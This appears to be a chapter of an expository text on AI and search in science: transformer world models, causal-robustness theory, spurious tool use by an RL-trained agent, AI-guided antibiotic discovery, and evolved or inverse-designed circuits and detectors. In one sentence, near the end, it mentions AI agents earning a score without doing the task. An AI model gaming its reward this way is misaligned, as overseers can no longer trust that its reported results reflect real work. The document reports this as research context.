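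Longer sequences expose such a program, because two boards may allow the same next move but differ in which moves are legal fifty turns later. Vafa and colleagues therefore proposed two tests. One checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state, and the other checks whether it distinguishes the continuations of different states. Researchers can also interrupt a sequence, ask the model for a new quantity, or look for the state inside the network and edit it. All these tests require a candidate for the true model, and researchers in an unfamiliar science may not have one.

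### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to transformers that predicted the next turn of taxi rides in Manhattan. They trained one network on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with random variations to imitate traffic, and one on random walks through the streets. All three networks chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths produced the true shortest path 97% of the time.

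The researchers then replaced some of the networks' chosen turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with variations | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
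| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Even the network trained on random walks seemed to lack a coherent map. When two routes led to the same place, it allowed the same continuations only about half the time. The street map that the researchers drew from its routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a check, they also drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, and that map was much closer to the real one.

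Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the network's activity at each intersection to get a signature for it. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these signatures to identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. To check that the network used the signatures, they replaced the current intersection's signature with that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the turn that would have been correct from that other intersection. It did so in 8% of trials with random signatures and never without an edit.

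The network had an accurate map but sometimes misidentified its position on it. Thousands of intersection signatures overlap inside the network, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the signature of a wrong intersection can become stronger. This happened mostly on unusually long journeys. Rides in the training data typically began 9 moves from the destination, compared with 32 in the test that produced the distorted map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signature after every move, the success rate on a hard detour test rose from 63% to 72%, so this repair did not prevent every failure.

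Their results also support the 2024 conclusion for the other two networks. Only 13% of intersections could be identified as reliably in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17% in the one trained on varied shortest paths. Both networks completed almost none of their rides with the hard detours. All three networks were nearly perfect at choosing the next turn, but only one had a good internal map. The training data probably explains the difference, since random walks include many more turns away from the destination than shortest paths do.

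Networks trained on the board game Othello show a similar pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that one trained on synthetic games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. In another experiment, researchers edited an Othello network's representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike those in training. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites this result as evidence of an internal model.

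A network can also learn part of the state. In the orbit paper, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to reproduce the whole board. The reproduced boards often had pieces wrong, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the true boards. Training on moves still helped with new questions about the board. A transformer judged which colour had more pieces correctly 96% of the time after such training and 75% of the time without it.

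### When adapting requires causal knowledge

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent which adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Their agent observes some features and makes one decision, as a doctor does when estimating a patient's risk. Someone then intervenes on the environment, perhaps by giving the patients a drug with side effects, and the agent is told what changed but cannot retrain. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible.

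If the agent has zero regret after every intervention of a certain simple kind, and after every random mixture of those interventions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the score. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

The proof relies on the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose that decision A beats decision B by a points after one intervention and loses by b points after another. If the first intervention happens with probability q and the second happens otherwise, the best decision changes when

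q × a = (1 − q) × b.

An observer who sees an optimal agent switch at q = 0.25 can infer that a is three times b. The observer can work out the probabilities and the directions of cause and effect by combining many such comparisons with the scoring rule, which the theorem assumes is known.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it cannot observe. The best decision must depend on the environment. The decision also must not influence the score by changing the environment, which rules out choosing a treatment that affects the patient's health, though Richens and Everitt expect that this restriction can be dropped. The theorem also excludes rare, finely balanced environments in which a cause has no effect on the expected score. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer interventions still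 learn part of the causal model.

Later papers extend the argument. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper that, according to its title, gets the result "even under mediation", meaning when decisions act through the environment. Richens, Everitt and two others also wrote *General agents contain world models* (2025).

The theorem is consistent with the orbit results, because the orbit network was trained only on undisturbed orbits and failed when its task changed. It is also consistent with the results from the 16 prediction tasks, which tested models on a few shifts rather than every possible intervention.

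### Choosing a tool for the wrong reason

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can observe the effects of their own actions, but they usually can't choose which tasks they receive. If a surface cue always accompanies one type of task in training, the agent can't separate the two. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens in this situation.

Researchers trained a language model with seven billion parameters on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In each training run, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, which web search helps answer. The cue was a made-up web index label, the word "reference" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between tags.

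They then ran a counterfactual test by giving the agent the same maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows the share of problems on which the agent searched the web. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a separate set of maths problems.

| Cue added in training | DeepMath, with / without cue | GSM8K, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web index label | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
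| "Reference" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |

Agents trained without the cues searched on fewer than 4% of the problems even when a cue was present, so the correlation in training had created the habit. The habit did not always show up in accuracy, because an agent can search, ignore the result and still solve the problem. On GSM8K, the web index label raised the search rate by 39 percentage points, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower.

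The agent did not develop a comparable habit of running Python on factual questions when cues related to code were added to the maths problems instead. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how much the agent had learned, since its accuracy during training rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on maths. When they attached the code cues to the factual questions, the search rate on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points, so a cue's meaning seems to matter too. Unlike the X-ray networks, which could easily learn simple cues first, this agent learned to respond to the cue only alongside a skill it was acquiring.

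The strength of the correlation also mattered. With the answer tags, searches on DeepMath increased by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but did not increase when 70% were. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To fix this, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary call. With a cue present, the agent then searched on at most 0.3% of the maths problems, without a general loss of accuracy. These cases were easy for the judge because its instructions treated web search on a maths problem as unnecessary. The results also don't show whether the penalty would discourage useful searches on factual questions.

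## Antibiotics chosen by a model that could not say why

The orbit and taxi networks failed when researchers changed the task. Such failures do less damage if someone tests each prediction before relying on it. In *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions used a neural network in this way to look for new antibiotics. They ranked thousands of molecules by how likely they were to stop bacteria growing, then tested the top 99 in the laboratory. About half worked. One was a candidate diabetes drug, which the researchers renamed halicin. Its structure was unlike that of most antibiotics, and the network gave no reason for ranking the drug highly.

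New antibiotics are hard to find. Most antibiotics in use come from soil microbes or are modified versions of microbial molecules, but searches of soil now keep finding the same substances. Drug companies have screened large collections of synthetic chemicals since the 1980s, but according to Stokes and colleagues this had produced no new antibiotics for patients. *48,015 → 0* (Rex and Bradford, 2024) describes a more recent attempt, in which researchers screened 48,015 compounds from three drug companies and had none left at the end.

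### Learning from 2,335 molecules

Stokes and colleagues first added each of 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs and natural products, to the bacterium *E. coli* and measured its growth after 16 hours. They labelled a molecule active if it reduced growth by at least 80%, and only 120 molecules (5.1%) did.

The researchers added the molecules themselves, so each label recorded the result of an intervention, and doctors' decisions could not confound it as they can in hospital records. The network could still learn non-causal links between parts of a molecule and its activity. For example, if every antibiotic in a family carries the same inert side group, that group predicts activity, although removing it would not change the activity.

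The network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as the lines between them. It turns the graph into a prediction as follows:

1. A program describes each atom and bond with a list of numbers, such as the atom's mass and whether the bond is single or double.
2. The network updates the numbers for every bond by combining them with the sum of the numbers for neighbouring bonds. It does this five times, so each bond's numbers come to reflect a larger piece of the molecule.
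3. It adds the results together to get one list of numbers for the whole molecule, and a program appends 200 standard chemical properties.
4. A final set of layers converts this list into a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the molecule is more likely to be active.

Training adjusts the weights used in the second and fourth steps. Nobody specifies which pieces of a molecule matter, and a person cannot interpret the combined list in chemical terms.

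The network had an average AUC of 0.896 on molecules held out from training. Each held-out set contained only about 234 molecules, of which about 12 would have been active. The held-out molecules came from the same collection as the training molecules, so a high score did not show that the network would work on unfamiliar kinds of molecules.

### How the researchers found halicin

The researchers then averaged the scores of 20 such networks for each of 6,111 molecules from the Drug Repurposing Hub, a library of drugs and drug candidates for human diseases. After removing molecules that were also in the training set, they tested the 99 with the highest scores and the 63 with the lowest. Of the top 99, 51 stopped *E. coli* growing, compared with two of the bottom 63.

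They chose among the 51 by looking for a molecule that was not yet an approved drug, had little structural similarity to the training molecules, and had low predicted toxicity. Halicin met all three conditions. It had ranked 89th, so they would have missed it if they had tested only the top 80. Four of the five alternative models ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th. That is weak evidence that the chosen network was better in general, because the comparison uses one molecule that the network was already known to have found.

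Chemists can measure how unusual a structure is with the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of small substructures two molecules share divided by the number of different substructures found in either. If one molecule has 30 substructures, another has 40 and they share 12, the similarity is 12/58, or about 0.21. Halicin has the same similarity to metronidazole, the closest antibiotic in the training set. Its similarity to the closest training molecule of any kind, an antiparasitic drug, is about 0.37.

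Two molecules can have a low similarity score and still share an important feature. *Deep learning and generative methods in cheminformatics and chemical biology* (2020) points out that halicin has a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) on a five-membered ring, as do metronidazole and another antibiotic, nitrofurantoin. The network may have ranked halicin highly partly because of this group. If so, its choice was less surprising than it seems from the similarity score, though it still led the researchers to a molecule that nobody was developing as an antibiotic.

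Halicin also worked in mice. In one experiment, the researchers infected wounds with *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a bacterium resistant to the usual drugs. After a day of treatment, five of six mice had too few bacteria to detect, while untreated wounds had about 100 million per gram. In another experiment, halicin cleared a gut infection from all four treated mice within 96 hours, and metronidazole did no better than an inactive liquid. The groups were very small, but the differences were large.

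### What halicin does to bacteria

The network was trained only on whether bacteria grew, so the researchers had to run separate experiments to learn how halicin works. They first tried to breed resistant *E. coli*, since the mutations might have pointed to halicin's target, but no resistance appeared in 30 days. They then measured how halicin changed the bacteria's gene activity. Genes for movement became less active, as happens when a bacterium loses the energy stored across its membrane.

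A bacterium stores this energy as differences in acidity and electric charge between the inside and outside of the cell. If one difference falls, the cell compensates by increasing the other. The researchers used a fluorescent dye that collects in the membrane and grows dimmer as the charge difference rises. The dye dimmed immediately when they added halicin, which suggests that halicin had collapsed the acidity difference. Tests with two other antibiotics supported this explanation. Tetracycline, which needs the acidity difference to enter the cell, worked less well with halicin, while kanamycin, which depends mainly on the charge difference, worked better.

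Exactly how halicin causes the collapse is less certain. Stokes and colleagues suggest that it binds iron before reaching the membrane. They found that deleting two genes to make *E. coli* resistant to nitrofurantoin did not protect it from halicin, so the shared nitro group does not mean the two drugs act the same way. But *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug* (2024) reports 18 mutations in halicin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, including one in a gene linked to metronidazole resistance. Nobody has shown that this mutation caused the resistance to halicin.

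### Searching 107 million molecules

Stokes and colleagues also tried the network on a library of 9,997 molecules assembled for tuberculosis research, which had little in common with the training molecules. The highest score was only about 0.37, compared with 0.97 in the first library. They tested the 200 highest-scoring molecules and the 100 lowest, and none was active against *E. coli*. The low scores were therefore informative, but ranking the molecules by score did not help to find an active one.

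The researchers retrained the network on all the results so far, then used it to score 107,349,233 molecules from ZINC15, an online database. This took four days and covered about a hundred times as many molecules as a laboratory could screen. More than 3,000 scored above 0.8. Of these, they kept only those with a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic, and obtained 23 for testing. Eight inhibited at least one of five species of bacteria, and two worked against several.

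### Explanations and generated molecules

In late 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues published a network that could identify the part of a molecule responsible for a high score. They measured antibiotic activity and toxicity to human cells for 39,312 compounds, then predicted both for 12,076,365 more, according to *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* (2026). Their method searches a high-scoring molecule for a smaller piece that would score highly on its own. It led them to a new structural class of antibiotics.

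Such an explanation describes what the network responds to, not what the molecule does inside a bacterium. But chemists can test it by making several molecules that contain the piece and others that lack it, then seeing which ones kill bacteria. This is easier than editing an X-ray to test for a shortcut, because the experiment gives a clear result even if no one knows what the edited molecule should do.

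More recently, researchers have generated new molecules instead of choosing from a library. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025) describes programs that repeatedly change or add to a structure while other models score its predicted activity. For gonorrhoea, the researchers began with a promising fragment and produced about seven million candidates containing it, according to Technology Networks' *AI-Designed Antibiotics Show Promise Against Drug-Resistant Bacteria*. They selected 80 to make, but chemists succeeded with only two. One of these, NG1, was strongly active. For *S. aureus*, the programs were free to build any structure and produced more than 29 million. Chemists made 22 of about 90 shortlisted compounds, and six were active, including DN1.

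NG1 and DN1 both reduced infections in mice. NG1 seems to act on a protein that helps build the bacterial outer membrane and that no existing antibiotic targets. James Collins, who led the study and also worked on halicin, told Fierce Biotech that the main obstacle was making the molecules, not computing time (*Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom*). Most of the work described here comes from Collins's group, but *Generative Deep Learning Pipeline Yields Potent Gram-Negative Antibiotics* (Köllen, Schuh and colleagues, 2025) describes results from a separate team in Munich using similar methods.

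### What has reached patients

As of October 2026, halicin, NG1, DN1 and the class that Wong and colleagues found had apparently not entered human trials. Phare Bio, a nonprofit that Collins co-founded, is working to improve NG1 and DN1. In 2025, eWeek's *MIT's Antibiotics Breakthrough* described them as years from use in patients.

Halicin may never become a pill or an injection. The antibiotic developer John Rex gave several reasons for doubt within days of its publication. In AMR.Solutions' *Chemicals vs. drugs (Part 1)* (2020), he noted that compounds that kill nearly every kind of bacteria often turn out to be too toxic for people. Halicin was originally designed to block a human enzyme involved in many important processes. In AMR.Solutions' *Chemicals vs. drugs (Part 2)* (2020), he added that its nitro group might cause mutations. Rex thought halicin could work as a cream, but saw little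 need for another one.

Halicin was selected partly for its low predicted toxicity, but that prediction was not strong evidence against these concerns. It came from a network trained on 1,478 molecules, only 94 of which had proved toxic in clinical trials.

In October 2026 the company Radical Numerics announced that one patient with a drug-resistant infection had received a different kind of AI-designed treatment, viruses that attack bacteria and have a surface protein redesigned by the company's model. The company has not disclosed what happened to the patient, according to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026). In the laboratory, the viruses had killed bacteria taken from the patient, but the microbiologist Brandon Berryhill warned in IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* that such experiments cannot reliably predict how a human infection will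 respond.

### Why a test can replace an explanation

Stokes and colleagues could accept predictions without a mechanism because they used them only to choose which molecules to test next. If a molecule's score was undeservedly high, they lost some time and materials testing it. They then decided whether to continue with a molecule based on how it affected bacteria in the dish.

A simple calculation shows when this approach is worthwhile. Suppose that a suggestion is good with probability p. Using it brings a gain G if it is good and a loss L if it is bad. A reliable test costs c and prevents anyone from using a bad suggestion. The average values are:

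- using the suggestion untested: pG − (1 − p)L
- testing it first: pG − c

Testing is the better choice when c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss that it prevents.

Suppose G and L are both 100 and the test costs 1. If "good" means active against bacteria, we can take p from the study's results.

| Source of the molecule | p | Value if used untested | Value if tested first | Testing is better if it costs less than |
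|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 99 from the first library | 0.515 | 3 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
| The 23 from ZINC15 | 0.348 | −30.4 | 33.8 | 65.2 |
| A random molecule from the training set | 0.051 | −89.7 | 4.1 | 94.9 |

Even when more than half the suggestions are good, using them untested is worth almost nothing on average, because the losses nearly cancel the gains. Testing each suggestion first raises the average value from 3 to 50.5, after subtracting 1 for the test.

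The network selects molecules with a higher chance p of being active. On average, finding one active molecule takes about two tests among its top 99, compared with almost 20 in the training set. A higher p also justifies more expensive tests. A test costing 20 would be worthwhile for one of the top 99 molecules but not for a random one, whose average gain is only 5.1.

The formulas have no term for the reason behind a suggestion. An explanation is still useful if it changes one of their quantities. For example, it could raise p by helping chemists choose better molecules to test next. But a reliable, cheap test removes most of the need to understand a suggestion before trying it.

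This would not have worked for the pneumonia model, because testing its prediction would have meant sending a patient with asthma home and exposing that patient to the loss L. The same problem applies to any treatment that doctors cannot try freely.

Being active in a dish is also only the first requirement for a useful drug. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, about 90% of candidates in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials. If the same rate applied to the 51 active molecules, about five of the original 99 would get past that phase. The number would probably be lower, because the 51 included molecules that nobody had checked for safety as antibiotics.

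Developers therefore run the cheapest tests first, so that fewer bad candidates reach the more expensive ones. According to AMR.Solutions, CO-ADD, a free screening service, first tests a compound on bacteria and fungi, because something that kills both is probably a general poison. It then checks whether the active compounds damage human or animal cells or act like detergents. Only compounds that pass go on to tests with many resistant strains and blood serum.

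### Harm that a test can miss

The calculation assumes a reliable test. If a test misses a share m of the bad suggestions, the value of testing falls to pG − (1 − p)mL − c. Testing is then better than using the suggestion untested only when c is below (1 − p)(1 − m)L.

Rare side effects are a common reason for such misses. Suppose a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of seeing no case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will be seriously harmed.

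Later research on halicin shows that slow effects are also easy to miss. A 2024 paper on animal pathogens, *Halicin*, reports that a strain of *S. aureus* did not become more resistant after 40 rounds of growth with a low dose of halicin. In the 2024 safety study, the concentration needed to stop the same standard strain rose from 8 to 64 micrograms per millilitre over 90 days of exposure. A developer who relied only on the shorter experiment would have been too optimistic about resistance. Cancer caused by mutations could take much longer to appear than either experiment lasted.

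### Molecules that resemble the training data

A network like this one is likely to favour molecules similar to the active ones it was trained on. Stokes and colleagues write that its accuracy declines as new molecules become less like the training set. This distribution shift is a particular problem here because bacteria are more likely to be resistant to drugs that resemble existing antibiotics. The researchers preferred unfamiliar structures when choosing halicin and the ZINC15 molecules, but a similarity filter only removes molecules from those the network scored highly, so it cannot recover an unusual antibiotic that scored low.

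Most of these omissions would go unnoticed, because laboratory tests reveal which high-scoring molecules don't work, but researchers rarely test low-scoring ones. The two active molecules among the bottom 63 in the first library show that some low-scoring molecules are useful. Researchers could estimate how many the network misses by testing a small random sample from the rest of a library.

### Comparing hit rates with ordinary screening

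A random sample would also provide a fair comparison with ordinary screening. The success rates of 51.5% among the top 99 molecules and 5.1% in the training set are not directly comparable, because the molecules came from different libraries. The library containing the top 99 may have had more antibiotics or close relatives of antibiotics, which would have been easy to find. Comparing the top 99 with the bottom 63 shows that the scores were informative, but it exaggerates the advantage over choosing at random.

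The 23 ZINC15 molecules had no comparison group. Their 35% success rate was also based on a looser standard than the first experiment's, since a molecule counted if it inhibited any of five species, not just *E. coli*. The generated compounds had a similar success rate, seven out of 24, but the 24 include only those that chemists managed to make.

Comparing these rates with the zero in the title of Rex and Bradford's newsletter would be even more misleading. That zero is the number of compounds left at the end of a screening project, while 51 of 99 is the number that passed the first test. The project must also have had early successes, because the original paper on the 48,015 compounds reported finding antibacterials.

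Radical Numerics reported a control group for its viruses, so its results allow a direct estimate of how much the model improved on chance, which the success rate for ZINC15 does not. Among variants with 11 to 15 changes to the protein, 69.9% of the model's designs could still infect bacteria and multiply, compared with 4.8% of variants with random changes. These are the company's own unreviewed figures, and they measure viability in the laboratory, not whether the viruses cure patients.

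## Circuits and instruments designed by search

A test can replace an explanation only under the conditions it covers. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex had a search program design an electronic circuit by trying each candidate on a real chip. The circuit did its task perfectly in the laboratory, but it relied on physical effects that engineers normally design around, and it became unreliable when the chip got a few degrees too cold. Later programs have searched mostly in simulators to design parts for wireless and optical chips and layouts for gravitational-wave detectors.

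### A circuit that evolved on a real chip

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. He used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from.

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) explains that this would be trivial with a clock to time the input, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure periods at least 20,000 times as long, which many people thought was impossible.

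The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection:

1. The program generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An attached device added up the output voltage during each tone.
3. It gave each string a score based on these ten readings.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. To fill the other 49 places, it favoured high-scoring parents, usually combined two of them, and changed two or three bits at random.
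5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations.

The score was

(1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |,

where k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants. Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output would score zero. Without this correction, tiny differences between the readings gave such useless circuits enough credit to trap the search. An earlier score, which only checked whether the output was above or below a threshold, had also failed. It gave no credit for the small improvements that the search had to build on.

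Running fifty five-second tests in each of 5,000 generations takes about two weeks. The best initial circuit produced five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100.

### Cells that mattered without a connection

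To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson had a program pick cells at random and hold each one's output constant. If the score didn't drop, the program left the cell that way and tried another. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells.

Some of the 32 logic cells had no chain of connections leading to the output. Disabling one of them badly disrupted the circuit, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which. Engineers usually keep the transistors in a logic cell fully on or fully off so that they can ignore such effects. The search had no such rule, so any effect that improved the output voltage could become part of the circuit.

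The X-ray networks also relied on incidental features of the place where they were trained, such as a metal token in the corner of an image. The token had no effect on anyone's lungs, but the stray coupling helped produce the circuit's output, so a causal effect can be as specific to one setting as a spurious correlation.

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on electrical properties such as resistance and capacitance, which change with temperature.

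He also suspected that the circuit would fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips are exactly alike. The 1997 paper reports a milder test, moving the circuits to a different region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another of the 50 circuits in the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new region. A further 100 generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance.

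### Wireless chip components

In inverse design, engineers specify the behaviour they want, and a program searches for a structure that produces it. Most inverse design uses a simulator to test candidates, since building every one would take too long.

Wireless chips are an attractive target for design by search because experts still design much of them by hand. In Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), the engineer Kaushik Sengupta calls them "fundamentally handcrafted". A designer usually picks a familiar shape for a component and adjusts its dimensions. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Sengupta's group and its collaborators instead searched for components of nearly any shape that would meet a given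 specification. For a filter, the specification sets how much of a signal should pass through and how much should bounce back at each frequency; for an antenna, it also covers the radiation.

The program treats a component as a grid of pixels, each with two possible values. A component 300 micrometres across has 15 by 15 pixels, which allows 2²²⁵ layouts, or about 5 × 10⁶⁷. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) uses a grid with the same number of pixels and replaces the slow simulator with a neural network that predicts a layout's behaviour in under a millisecond. Karahan and colleagues also replaced the simulator with neural networks, which they trained on simulated layouts, according to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*. They then ran an evolutionary search like Thompson's. Their search started from 4,000 random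 designs and favoured those whose predicted behaviour was closest to the target.

The clearest gain was speed. The program designed a component of this size in about six minutes, compared with 21 days for traditional methods. The six minutes presumably exclude simulating the training examples and training the network, which the group had to do only once for each component size. The researchers manufactured several designs, which performed about as well as the networks had predicted.

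An earlier paper from the group, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), reports an amplifier that works from 30 to 94 GHz and has an output network that looks arbitrary. In Electronics Online's article *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Sengupta says that "humans cannot really understand" such structures, but that these designs can work better.

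The early designs used a single layer of metal, while a modern chip can have up to two dozen. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a newer method from the University of Southern California that makes the chips smaller and improves their performance by using several layers.

### Photonic components

Photonic chips carry light through narrow channels instead of sending electric current through wires. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light and Harvard University used inverse design for splitters that separate colours, sorters that separate light by its spatial pattern, and mirrors. They describe the method in *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (2025), a preprint of a paper that Nature Communications published in May 2026.

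The search used gradients to adjust the structure in small steps, much as training adjusts a neural network's weights. Unlike training, it didn't need example data.

The new parts are each about 500 times smaller than conventional ones, according to Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition*, though Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* gives the figure as "up to 500 times". If the figure refers to area, the parts are about 22 times shorter on each side. The splitter is about 5 micrometres across, and the mirrors are about 11 micrometres long.

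The researchers built and measured all three kinds. The mirrors reflected up to 98.5% of the light. At that rate, about a fifth of the light would remain after 100 reflections if there were no other losses. As of the Live Science report, nobody had combined the parts into a complete optical circuit.

In the Harvard statement, the researchers describe what the parts do to light but don't explain why a particular pattern of holes and ridges works. Toby Bi, the study's first author, says the search often finds a structure "no human would have drawn".

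### Gravitational-wave detectors

A gravitational wave is a ripple in space-time, produced for example when two black holes merge. The American detector LIGO splits a laser beam and sends the halves down perpendicular arms four kilometres long. A passing wave slightly stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the beams combine when they return. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in Physical Review X in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors.

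Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, each with its own distances and mirror reflectivities to adjust. To avoid trying the layouts one by one, Krenn and colleagues simulated a grid of beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam), each surrounded by four more mirrors. Making a mirror completely transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a program can move from one layout to another by gradually changing the grid's numerical settings. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 of these settings.

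The program maximised sensitivity in a chosen range of frequencies, with limits on laser power, mirror quality and length. The researchers first tuned Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present design, for the same frequencies, so any advantage the program's designs still had over it had to come from their layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain over tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
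|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

For the lowest frequencies, tuning the human design seems to have contributed more to the improvement than changing the layout. The table shows gains at the best frequency in each range. The average gains are lower, at 1.6 for supernovae and 4.1 for neutron-star mergers. Even these would matter a lot to astronomers, because a detector that is r times as sensitive can detect the same event r times as far away, and so covers r³ times the volume of space. With a gain of 4.1, it could detect about 69 times as many mergers.

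All these results come from simulation, and the main comparison leaves out thermal noise, the random motion of atoms in the mirrors. Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for their simplified designs and found it unacceptably high in those with very short light paths, so they raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. The general-purpose detector would still need better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

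### What makes these designs dependable

A search program favors designs that score well, even if the score is high only because of an error in the simulator or the scoring method. Krenn and colleagues measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, their program produced detectors that were sensitive almost exclusively at the frequencies being checked. AI agents exploit a similar weakness when they earn a score without doing the task.

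Searching also makes ordinary prediction errors more serious. Suppose the true quality of candidate designs has a standard deviation of 1, and a network predicts it with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. If a program picks the design with the highest predicted quality out of 4,000, the winner will average about 4.0 in predicted quality and about 3.2 in true quality. The network's errors average zero over all the designs, but the winner is likely to be one that it overestimated. Engineers can correct for this by running the most promising designs through the full simulator before building any.

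A careful simulation can closely match reality. In *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements*, Zhou, Bannister and colleagues (2026) built a filter designed by a neural network and a genetic algorithm. As predicted in simulation, the filter let through more than 90% of the signal's power up to 7 GHz and less than 1% above 9.5 GHz.

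The search also has to allow for manufacturing limits. A design that works only with a hole 10 nanometres wide is useless if the factory can't make holes that small. The photonics researchers built minimum feature sizes and tolerance of manufacturing errors into their algorithm. For the detectors, Krenn and colleagues checked tolerance after the search. They changed parameters by 1% and by 0.1%, then readjusted the lasers and other operator-controlled settings. This recovered the lost sensitivity in most cases, but a few parts would need very precise manufacturing.

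To make evolved circuits more robust, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. In symbols, his experiment had searched for the design d with the highest score S(d, c₀) under one set of conditions c₀. The proposed search would instead maximise

[S(d, c₁) + … + S(d, c₁₀)] / 10,

or the lowest of the ten scores if a single failure would be unacceptable.

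The final test should use chips that played no part in the search, just as a medical model should be tested on patients who were not in its training data. Ten new chips are a small sample. If a quarter of all chips would fail, ten chosen at random would still all work about 6% of the time.

### What engineers lose without an explanation

Human designers divide a circuit into parts, limit how the parts can affect one another, and build larger units from them. Thompson points out that these restrictions make design manageable but rule out many efficient circuits. The restrictions also make maintenance easier. If a radio with separate tuning and amplifying stages goes quiet, a technician can measure the signal between them and replace the faulty stage. The technician may have no such place to measure in a structure where every piece affects every other.

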